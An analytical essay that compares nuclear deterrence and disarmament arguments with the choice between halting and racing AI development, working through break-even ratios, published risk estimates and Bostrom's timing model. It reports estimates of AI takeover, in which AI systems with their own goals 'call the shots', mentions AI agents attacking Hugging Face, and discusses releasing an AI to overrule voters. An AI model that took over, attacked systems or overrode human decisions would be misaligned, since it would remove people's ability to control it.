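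### McMahan's rival premise

McMahan proposed his own rule as the sixth premise of his argument for disarmament. Under this rule, a policy is better if it lowers the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the probability of a significantly less bad one, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease. The policy must also not have other bad effects large enough to cancel the advantage.

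In the second table, disarmament lowers the risk of war by 18 percentage points and raises the risk of domination by 16, so it passes McMahan's test easily. In the first table, it lowers the risk of war by 9 points and raises the risk of domination by 28. Disarmament fails the test there, but this failure does not support deterrence, because McMahan stated only when the policy that reduces the worse risk is superior. He could still have argued for disarmament by claiming that war was more than 3.1 times as bad as domination.

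If disarmament reduces the risk of war by more than it increases the risk of domination, it lowers the total risk of disaster. Kavka's principle and McMahan's premise then both favour it, provided its other effects are not too bad. They conflict only when disarmament increases the risk of domination by slightly more than it reduces the risk of war.

Suppose disarmament reduced the risk of war from 10 to 1 percent and raised the risk of domination from 2 to 12 percent. Kavka would keep the weapons, because disarming would raise the total risk from 12 to 13 percent. McMahan would give them up, which is the better choice for anyone who thinks war is at least 1.2 times as bad as domination, because removing 9 points of war risk then outweighs adding 10 points of domination risk. But cases this close are a small part of the dispute, and Kavka and McMahan reached opposite conclusions mainly because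 they disagreed about how much disarmament would change each risk.

McMahan's premise is vague about what counts as a "significantly greater" increase. He also admitted an exception to it, accepting that it might be rational to prefer deterrence when disarmament makes Soviet domination close to certain. Suppose disarmament carried a 99 percent risk of domination, while deterrence carried an 80 percent risk of war and a 5 percent risk of domination. Disarmament would then increase the risk of domination by 94 points, which is not much greater than the 80-point decrease in the risk of war. But only deterrence would offer a real chance, 15 percent, of escaping both.

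### Estimates of the risk of nuclear war

All these rules except maximin require some idea of how likely nuclear war was, and experts have never agreed about that. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) describes a 2005 survey in which Senator Richard Lugar's office asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 replies ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 people chose the most common answer, between 1 and 9 percent.

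People who had handled the same crisis together could disagree just as much about its risk. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy said he had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a generation later that the odds had been no higher than one in a hundred. Scouras thinks either figure can still be defended.

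Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, thinks people can do better by studying the steps that lead to a war. Engineers use this method, probabilistic risk assessment, to estimate the chance of accidents that have not yet happened, for example at nuclear power plants. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, applied it to a single route, a new crisis over Cuba:

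| Step | Hellman's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | Three such events in fifty years |
| It becomes a major crisis | One in three | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | Participants' views of the 1962 crisis |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | His own judgement |

Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of full-scale war of between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. Over a 78-year lifetime, the risk is between 1.5 percent and about one in three. Hellman thinks even this understates the total danger, because a war could also begin over Berlin, Georgia or somewhere nobody has thought of. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he puts the total at roughly 1 percent a year.

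There is only a little historical evidence for the early steps. Hellman lists three events. The one that led to a crisis was the American deployment of nuclear missiles in Turkey, which began in 1961. The other two were President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again and American plans for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Another researcher might leave out the missile defences or add two more events.

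Hellman set aside Bundy's estimate when judging the probability that a nuclear weapon would be used, because the president's advisers had not known how dangerous the situation was. American destroyer crews were dropping small depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface, unaware that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On one submarine, where it was over 120 degrees Fahrenheit, the captain reportedly thought war had broken out and ordered his crew to arm the torpedo. Another officer talked him out of using it, and this became public only in 2002.

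The Soviet force in Cuba also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, which several of Kennedy's military advisers were urging. Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, later said that invading American troops would almost certainly have been attacked with nuclear weapons.

On October 27, the day of the confrontation with the submarines, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the permission their orders required. A second U-2 got lost on a flight from Alaska and entered Soviet airspace, and fighters took off to intercept it. Either incident could have led to a wider war that neither leader had chosen.

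Turning such episodes into probabilities takes a lot of guesswork. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 percent that the submarine would have fired, partly because one of the two officers wanted to. He uses similar reasoning about Kosovo in 1999, when an American general gave an order that risked a fight with Russian troops at Pristina airport and a British general refused it. One of the two generals thought the risk worth taking, so Hellman starts with an estimate of 50 percent. Two people are far too few to support a percentage, and Hellman partly recognises this, since he calls the figure rough and asks for further analysis.

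He argues that a rough figure can still be useful. If deterrence had a one in 100 million chance of failing each year, the world could accept that risk. At 1 percent a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. An estimate wrong by a factor of ten is good enough to distinguish between those two situations.

Estimates of the risk of war under deterrence may not be good enough to choose between deterrence and disarmament. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to about 26 percent over thirty years. If that replaces the 10 percent in the first table, disarmament becomes better for anyone who thinks war is more than about 1.1 times as bad as domination. A risk of 0.02 percent a year, the low end of Hellman's range for Cuba alone, comes to 0.6 percent over the same period. Deterrence would then be less likely than disarmament to end in either war or domination, so it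 would be better however bad war was.

The other three probabilities are even harder to estimate. Hellman could study dozens of cases where deterrence nearly failed, but no nuclear superpower has ever disarmed while facing another, so there are no near misses to use in estimating the risk of domination. Scouras warns that analysts often do not know whether a proposed change would make people safer. For instance, smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less destructive, but governments that feared war less might be more willing to risk one.

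An argument can hold despite this much uncertainty if its threshold is far enough from any plausible estimate. Lackey supposed that a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, would kill 200 million people outside the United States. American drivers killed about 20,000 people a year, so they would take 10,000 years to kill as many. Lackey asked whether anyone could honestly believe that deterrence would last more than 10,000 years without a catastrophe. It is hard to believe that even if Hellman's total is ten times too high. The comparison shows that deterrence was more dangerous than driving, but it doesn't show that deterrence was more dangerous than disarmament.

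### Decades without a nuclear war

The absence of nuclear war does not show that the danger was small, although it is the obvious evidence that deterrence was safe. Katzenstein (2025) notes in *The Missiles of 1962* that eighty years without a nuclear war would have astonished experts in the late 1940s, who expected that civilisation might not survive much longer and whose most pessimistic forecasts were wrong.

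Hellman counts sixty-six years of deterrence, from 1955 to the time he was writing. If the risk of war had been 5 percent a year, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been only about 3 percent, so the peaceful record is strong evidence against a risk that high. At 1 percent a year the chance would have been 52 percent, and at 0.01 percent over 99 percent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under a yearly risk of 0.01 percent as under one of 1 percent, although the second risk is a hundred times greater. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally probable should still think there is about a one in three chance that the higher one is right.

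No passenger had ever died on the supersonic airliner Concorde before July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde had made so few flights that this single accident turned it, statistically, from the safest airliner into the most dangerous. Its tyres had been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those of other airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Hellman argues that analysing these partial failures might have led to the fleet being grounded in time, and that the near misses of the nuclear age deserve the same attention.

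But a near miss can also be evidence of safety. Somebody stopped the submarine captain, and somebody refused the order at Pristina. Katzenstein emphasises how much officers at this level did to prevent disaster when organisations or machines went wrong. A long list of close calls is less frightening than it looks if military systems usually contain such people, but more frightening if the world was lucky in who was on duty. To judge which is true, one would also need to know how many times an officer could have made the fatal choice.

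A yearly average also hides how unevenly the risk was spread. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in the sixty-six years. Nobody can predict when the next such month will come, so we can infer little from a quiet decade about how the next crisis will end.

Katzenstein is more sceptical than Hellman about putting numbers on such dangers. He distinguishes risk, which people can calculate, from uncertainty, which they cannot, and argues that Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, drew back because they came to dread a war neither could control. Thomas Schelling, perhaps the leading theorist of deterrence, could not understand why Kennedy's circle was so anxious. When the film director Stanley Kubrick asked him soon afterwards how a nuclear war might plausibly start, Schelling could not think of a way, even though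 a submarine crew had recently come close to starting one. Still, Katzenstein considers the writer Nate Silver's assumption of a 0.35 percent yearly risk of large-scale nuclear war not unreasonable. That rate implies about an even chance of such a war within two hundred years.

### Precautionary principles

Environmental regulators often lack reliable probabilities too, and many have adopted a precautionary principle. On a weak version, uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse failing to prevent it. On a strong version, the mere possibility of serious harm is a reason to take serious measures against it.

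Critics object that serious measures can be dangerous too. The strong version treats any possible catastrophe as a reason to act, so when the action might also end in catastrophe, it gives an equally good reason not to act. For example, a cautious person could reject deterrence to avoid gambling on nuclear weapons, or reject disarmament to avoid gambling on Soviet restraint.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the principle more precise in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He started from the complaint that it had neither an accepted definition nor criteria for applying it. His solution was to use maximin, but only under conditions that he took largely from the political philosopher John Rawls:

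- **Unknown odds:** The people choosing have no reliable probabilities, or have good reason to give little weight to the ones they have.
- **Small gains:** They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- **Unacceptable alternatives:** The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- **Realistic threats:** The outcomes they fear are real possibilities and not just imaginable ones.

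These conditions exclude the silliest results of maximin. Suppose a factory can use a cheap solvent that might poison a town's water, or a slightly more expensive one that is known to be harmless. If nobody can estimate the danger, Gardiner's principle implies that the factory should use the harmless solvent, because saving a little money matters much less than avoiding mass poisoning.

In the nuclear case, the odds were unknown, the threats were realistic, and the worst outcome of deterrence was unacceptable. But the case did not meet the condition in Gardiner's principle that people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. If disarmament was the cautious option, that minimum was at best life under Soviet rule, and most people cared a great deal about the political freedom they stood to gain above it. The principle therefore does not support disarmament, nor does it support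 deterrence, which guaranteed even less.

Someone who had already decided that life under Soviet rule was tolerable and nuclear war was not could still apply the principle and disarm. But those judgments were most of what the two sides were arguing about.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner's principle does not capture people's intuitions about caution, even in standard environmental cases, and that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation captures them better. It adds that these practices cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. This seems true to how careful people behave. A captain in fog can slow down, sound the horn and post a lookout without following any general rule about worst cases. Such habits can make a chosen course safer, but they are less useful for deciding between two courses that are both dangerous.

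Another way to loosen maximin is to give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the rest. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) considers two reasons for doing so. One is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. The other is risk avoidance, or caring more about how things might go badly than about how they might go well. The paper argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for a precautionary principle.

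This difference affects the choice about nuclear disarmament. A person who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to avoid disarmament because nobody has tried it, even if its worst outcome is milder. Scouras shows some of this attitude when he calls the abolition of nuclear weapons an untested gamble and prefers slow, measured reductions. A person who wants to avoid the worst outcomes would instead give extra weight to war. This rule now gives an answer, but only because it uses probabilities again. If this person counts each percentage point of war risk twice, disarmament is better in the first table whenever war is more than about 1.6 times as bad as domination, instead of 3.1 times.

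Precaution is easiest to apply when one possible mistake can be reversed, as Russell and McMahan thought Soviet rule could be. When one choice might end in catastrophe and the other in a stable global tyranny, caution about irreversible harm counts against both, so people have to use whatever rough estimates they can defend to compare how likely and how bad the two outcomes are.

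## The comparison worked with present estimates

A halt is worth its dangers if the catastrophe risk it removes matters more than the tyranny risk it adds. Let *R* be the number of times worse catastrophe is than stable global tyranny, with both measured against a future that has neither. If that future is equally good under both policies, expected utility favours the halt when

*R* > (tyranny risk under the halt − tyranny risk under the race) ÷ (catastrophe risk under the race − catastrophe risk under the halt)

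The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. If a halt adds 6 percentage points of tyranny risk and removes 2 points of catastrophe risk, it is better for anyone who thinks catastrophe is more than three times as bad as tyranny. A halt that adds no tyranny risk and removes some catastrophe risk is better however small *R* is. The formula does not cover a halt that leaves catastrophe risk unchanged. Such a halt could be worthwhile only if it made tyranny less likely.

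People who care about the whole future will find it hard to justify a large *R*. For extinction to be ten times as bad as a permanent tyranny, the tyranny would have to preserve 90 percent of the value of a good future. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today can more easily defend a large *R*.

### What the published numbers estimate

In 2023 Nora Belrose gave rough figures for both sides of the comparison while defending her case against a pause. She put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if a worldwide pause worked, and the existential risk from a technical failure to align AI at 1 to 2 percent. She thought a working pause would very likely require some form of global government, though she allowed that an ordinary treaty might be enough. One critic objected that a world body with its own military and a treaty with shared inspections are too different to be given a single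 probability of tyranny. Belrose's numbers are now mainly of historical interest because they date from well before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

More recent estimates of the danger from AI are much higher. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In reply, Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His estimate has no upper limit. Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A year earlier Dario Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", as quoted by Windows Central. His number is difficult to use here because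 a world dictatorship would also count as things going really badly.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own would "call the shots" and nobody who wanted to stop them could (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at 10 percent within one year and near 50 percent within three if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he also sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, whether or not it would do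 so.

Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that a takeover would kill many people, but some or all might survive under the rule of machines they could not remove. If that rule were repressive, it would meet the definition of a stable global tyranny, so part of his 50 percent may belong on the tyranny side of the comparison.

The best recent source on concentrated power is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey in several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts gave an 18 percent chance (95 percent confidence interval about 12 to 25 percent) that AI-driven concentration of power would do catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they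 were. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 11 percent. The same precautions lowered the estimate for AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones by 8 points, to 9 percent.

In this survey, "catastrophic" covered global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in, but also more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe from concentrated power without expecting a permanent world dictator. The experts rated only risks they claimed to know about, and just 80 claimed expertise in this one. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do. They cite a forecasting tournament that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 3 percent for the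 whole century, less than a third of what Hubinger expects in ten years.

The survey is still useful because its questions were about a world without a halt. If continued competition carries even half that risk of ending in tyranny, it is a mistake to attribute the whole risk of tyranny to the halt.

### Four illustrations

Hubinger, Christiano and the Delphi panel did not estimate how likely tyranny would be under a halt, so the illustrations below use 35 percent, the middle of Belrose's range. The other inputs combine estimates that cover different periods and outcomes, and some are invented. The illustrations show how the comparison works and are not forecasts.

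| Illustration | Race: tyranny | Race: catastrophe | Halt: tyranny | Halt: catastrophe | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Belrose's figures | 0% | 1.5% | 35% | 0% | 23 |
| B. Higher catastrophe risk | 0% | 10% | 35% | 0% | 3.5 |
| C. The race also risks tyranny | 25% | 10% | 35% | 0% | 1 |
| D. As C, but the halt may fail | 25% | 10% | 32.5% | 6% | 1.9 |

With Belrose's figures, a halt makes sense only for someone who thinks catastrophe is more than 23 times as bad as tyranny. To think so, a person who cares about the whole future would have to believe that life under the tyranny would keep at least about 96 percent of the value of a free future. Her opposition to a pause therefore follows from her estimates without any unusual view about freedom.

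Raising the catastrophe risk to 10 percent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, lowers the ratio to 3.5. A tyranny would then have to keep about 71 percent of the future's value. Many people would still choose the race on these numbers, including some who think extinction is clearly worse than tyranny.

Illustration C adds the risk that racing leads to tyranny through a victorious rival or a coup at home. It puts this risk at 25 percent, the top of the Delphi panel's interval, which is generous because the panel also counted many other outcomes as catastrophic. The halt now raises the risk of tyranny by only 10 points and lowers the risk of catastrophe by the same amount, so it is better for anyone who thinks catastrophe is even slightly worse than tyranny. If the race's tyranny risk were above 35 percent, the halt would lower both risks.

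A halt may also fail because someone cheats. If the failure did no damage beyond restarting the race, the ratio would stay at 1 however likely failure was. A 50 percent chance of failure, for example, would halve both the tyranny risk added and the catastrophe risk removed. Treaties can fail in this harmless way, as the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 did when it outlawed war but didn't prevent the Second World War, which few people think it caused.

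A failed halt does more damage if the country that cheats works in secret, with less testing, and the others keep their new surveillance powers. In Illustration D, the halt has an even chance of failing, and a failed halt leaves a 12 percent risk of catastrophe and a 30 percent risk of tyranny. The ratio rises to 1.9. If failure were 90 percent likely, the risks would be 10.8 and 30.5 percent, both higher than under the race, and no value of *R* could justify attempting a halt. The quality of inspections therefore matters to both sides, including people who fear the inspectors.

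All four illustrations also assume that a successful halt removes the danger permanently, but a halt might only postpone it. If developers resumed after fifteen years and still faced a 6 percent risk, the halt in illustration B would have removed 4 percentage points of risk instead of 10, and the ratio would be almost 9.

Christiano's figure instead supports a halt. If a race carried a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and a halt removed all of that risk but added 35 points of tyranny risk, the ratio of tyranny risk added to catastrophe risk removed would be 0.7. The halt would then be better even for someone who thought tyranny somewhat worse than extinction.

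Kavka's disaster avoidance principle picks the policy with the lowest total risk of disaster, which amounts to setting *R* at 1. It favours the race in A, B and D. In D, the total is 35 percent for the race and 38.5 percent for the halt. In C the totals are equal, so the principle does not decide between them, while McMahan's premise favours the halt because the rise in the lesser risk is no greater than the fall in the worse one. With Christiano's figure, Kavka's principle also favours the halt, since the total is 35 percent for the halt and 50 percent for the race. But Kavka meant the principle for cases with a good chance of avoiding disaster, and an even chance is hardly a good one.

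### Bostrom's case for haste

The break-even formula leaves out the harm of delaying any benefits AI would bring. In illustration C, the halt has a 65 percent chance of avoiding both disasters. If the delay were a tenth as bad as tyranny, it would add the equivalent of 6.5 percentage points of tyranny risk, a tenth of that 65 percent, and the ratio would rise from 1 to about 1.7.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a much larger harm from delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing AI to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

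His analysis counts only people who already exist. It asks which launch date would give them the longest expected lives, and in later versions adjusts for the quality of those lives. In the simplest model people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, they would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old forever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

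(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. The limit is that high because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

Never launching and launching today are not the only options, so Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk during a delay. Waiting costs lives too, and the best moment to launch comes when another year of research no longer lowers the risk enough to make up for a year of ordinary deaths. His formula gives these delays:

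| Risk if launched today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The delays are longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because waiting is pointless if research is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. Even after a 9.4-year delay, developers in the model launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

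Some of Bostrom's refinements favour waiting longer. People may value the near future more than the distant one, or value an extra year less when they already expect to live for centuries. Other refinements favour haste, such as assuming a better quality of life after superintelligence, or giving extra weight to the old, sick and poor, who have less to lose. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AGI is available and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

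The model probably overestimates the number of deaths during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, starting now, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. But the actual figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Roughly a third as many people would die during a five-year pause as the model assumes.

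Bostrom's calculations do not include tyranny, though he mentions it in a list of ways a pause could backfire. The list includes a control apparatus that makes the future more totalitarian, a ban that becomes permanent, and cheating that drives development into secret programmes. A launch that kills nobody could also put a dictator in charge of the new medicine. Including that possibility barely changes his simplest result. If a quarter of successful launches led to a tyranny in which life had no value, the limit on acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 96 percent, because the other three quarters would still offer 1,400 good years.

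He leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds and several stranger considerations, and says the analysis alone does not support any policy. He has also said in online discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, but that it may be part of a better view.

### Who counts

Leaving out future generations can make the recommended wait much shorter. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks instead when launching would give humanity as a whole the best chance of surviving. Individual deaths are then no longer a reason to launch sooner, but other threats to the species are. If those threats amount to 0.1 percent a year, the launch risk starts at 50 percent, and research removes a tenth of the remaining launch risk each year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is below 1 percent. With the same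 rate of research, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model is after 9.4 years, when the risk is 19 percent. Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

One objection to counting only the living is that it would justify taking such gambles repeatedly. Since nearly 1 percent of people die each year, someone who counts only the living might accept about a 1 percent risk of extinction to get a cure for ageing one year sooner. A civilisation that took a 1 percent risk every year would have a 63 percent chance of destroying itself within a century.

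Defenders can reply that the gamble needs to succeed only once. After AI has cured ageing, few people die each year, so there is little left to gain by taking more risks. This is a good answer if the first success brings everything people could want. But suppose a later technology offered to extend lives from 1,400 years to 100,000. Bostrom's simplest model implies that people should accept up to a 98.6 percent chance of extinction to get it. Diminishing returns to a longer life would lower that number, which is a reason to treat them as essential to the argument.

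Counting future beings can cause a different problem if most of them are machines. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks attacked total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness minus total suffering. If AI systems can be happy and turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people can, a total utilitarian might want to give them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which such AI systems get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get the rest.

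Hendrycks worries most about a conflict between this ideal and human control. If voters decided to limit the power of AI permanently, a utilitarian at an AI company might regard the decision as a harmful lock-in because it would prevent a vast number of happy artificial lives. The utilitarian might then release an AI system that could overrule the voters, even at some risk of human extinction. This person has a very low *R* in the break-even formula. If happy machines preserved 90 percent of the future's value after humans died out, extinction would be only a tenth as bad as a tyranny that preserved none. A race would then be preferable even with Christiano's figure.

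The argument is right that values can reverse the comparison, but there is little evidence that people at AI companies would act on such values. Hendrycks relies partly on marriages, shared houses and past membership of the effective altruism movement, and concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. Total utilitarians who doubt that machines would be happy have an unusually strong reason for caution, since they count all the human lives that extinction would prevent. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk.

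Hendrycks proposes that people give more weight to those with whom they are more closely connected, a view he calls Eigenism. It would rule out sacrificing humanity for digital minds with no close connection to us. But it would not clearly favour a halt, because someone with a dying parent is much more closely connected to that parent than to people who will live in a thousand years. It could therefore support developing AI quickly, as Bostrom's model does. It would also let an American give less weight to people in neutral countries, which Russell and McMahan thought was a serious mistake in arguments about nuclear war.

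### Which inputs drive the answer

The risk of catastrophe varies most between estimates. Replacing Belrose's 1.5 percent with Christiano's 50 percent divides the break-even ratio by more than thirty. A person who accepts a figure near Belrose's should probably oppose a strict halt unless they think it could avoid nearly all of the risk of tyranny that Belrose feared. For someone who accepts 10 percent or more, the answer depends mainly on how much more likely tyranny is under a halt than under a race.

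That difference is very sensitive to small errors in either number because both may be large. If the tyranny risk under the halt is 35 percent and the halt removes 10 points of catastrophe risk, raising the tyranny risk under the race from 12 to 25 percent, the two ends of the Delphi panel's interval, lowers the ratio from 2.3 to 1. Many people's *R* probably lies in that range, so a revised estimate alone could change which option they favor.

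The risk of tyranny under a halt has the least evidence behind it. Belrose's range was a rough guess about a mixture of very different institutions. The type of institution matters a lot in Caplan's much older estimates, which put the risk far higher for a single world government than for many independent countries. If a treaty between rival governments carried a 20 percent risk of tyranny instead of 35, the halt in illustration C would be less likely than the race to end in tyranny or catastrophe.

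## Policies meant to lower both risks

During the Cold War, some governments, philosophers and churches looked for ways to make nuclear war less likely without leaving one side at the other's mercy. Most of the AI proposals of 2026 similarly aim to slow the most dangerous work without creating an authority that could rule the world.

### Cold War ways out

If the United States and the Soviet Union had disarmed together under inspection, neither could have destroyed or blackmailed the other. In 1961 their negotiators, John McCloy and Valerian Zorin, agreed on principles for complete disarmament, but not on what inspectors could check. The United States wanted them to check the weapons each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed, because a country could scrap a thousand missiles in public and hide another thousand. The Soviet government regarded this as spying, and no treaty on complete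 disarmament followed. Inspection worked better for narrower agreements. Under a 1987 treaty, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The United States left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned.

McMahan left room for a policy he called minimal deterrence, of keeping the smallest arsenal guaranteed to deter a nuclear attack and using it to deter nothing else. A few missile submarines would still have made nuclear blackmail dangerous for the blackmailer. But they could not have destroyed the Soviet arsenal in a surprise attack, so Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fire first in a crisis. In exchange, NATO would have had to deter a conventional invasion with conventional forces.

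A government that cuts its nuclear arsenal in stages can watch how its rival responds, and stop or rebuild if the rival takes advantage. McMahan thought Soviet leaders might answer American disarmament with cuts of their own, partly because it would have removed the missile silos and bomber bases that many Soviet warheads were meant to hit.

Governments have tried at least two experiments of this kind. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, having lost about eighteen months of testing. In September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The Soviet Union dissolved about three months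 after that, so his answer is weak evidence of how a confident rival would respond.

Neither superpower adopted minimal deterrence. Their combined arsenals fell from more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 10,000 today, which is still far more than the policy would require. China came closest to it, keeping a couple of hundred warheads for several decades, but began a large expansion around 2020.

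In *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter of May 1983, the American Catholic bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". They said the United States could keep nuclear weapons to prevent others from using theirs, but it could not plan to win a nuclear war or seek superiority, and it had to judge every new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely. The bishops were following Pope John Paul II, who had told the United Nations in 1982 that deterrence might be acceptable as a step towards disarmament.

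The bishops' letter accepted nuclear deterrence as a temporary measure but set no deadline, and nobody had the authority to rule that the government had broken the conditions. The bishops reviewed their position in 1988 and kept it. Deterrence outlasted the Cold War by decades, and about 15,000 nuclear weapons still existed in 2017, when Pope Francis condemned their possession outright. A halt to AI development that is meant to be temporary but has no end date could also last much longer than intended.

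### When waiting pays

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision. Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or ten years from now. A dam is permanent and is worth 6 in each of two ten-year periods. The wild valley is worth 5 in the first period and either 1 or 9 in the second, with equal chances, depending on what biologists find there.

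| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Never build | 5 | 5 on average | 10 |
| Wait, learn the valley's value, then choose | 5 | 7.5 on average | 12.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 5 | 6 | 11 |

A government that compared only the first two choices would build. But if it waits, it can build if the valley turns out to be worth 1 and keep the valley if it is worth 9. The average of 6 and 9 is 7.5, so waiting is the best choice. But if the biologists learn nothing, waiting is worth only 11, and if the permission to build lapses in the meantime, waiting amounts to never building and is worth 10. In either case the government should build at once.

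Releasing an AI system that nobody can withdraw is like building a dam, because neither is easily undone. Pausing first is worthwhile if people learn enough during the pause and can still release the system afterwards.

How much researchers would learn during a pause depends on when it comes. In September Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a pause should leave researchers free to study the strongest existing models, because stopping that work too would sacrifice much of what they could learn.

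A pause can also reveal what a rival will do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes what he considers the best course available. The United States would pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The plan resembles Gorbachev's eighteen-month moratorium on nuclear tests, but a delay of that length could matter far more in AI than it did in nuclear testing.

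Some people doubt that anyone could lift a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, pseudonym, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on huge investment and that investors who were scared off would not return, so a pause would become a long "AI winter". But by the same account, chips would keep getting cheaper, so a later generation could still build superintelligence. The loss would fall mainly on people who died in the meantime, which is serious but different from permanently losing the option to build it.

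Two other obstacles to a pause are worse. If a rival builds superintelligence during the pause, the country that waited may never recover its position. If the pause creates an enforcer that nobody can remove, the pause itself permanently closes off options. The case for keeping options open therefore supports short, limited pauses much more clearly than a full halt.

It also supports preparing for a pause before deciding on one. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, because society "may need the option to buy time", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory warned that the effort has to be international and that a bad version could make things worse.

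### Amodei's speed limit

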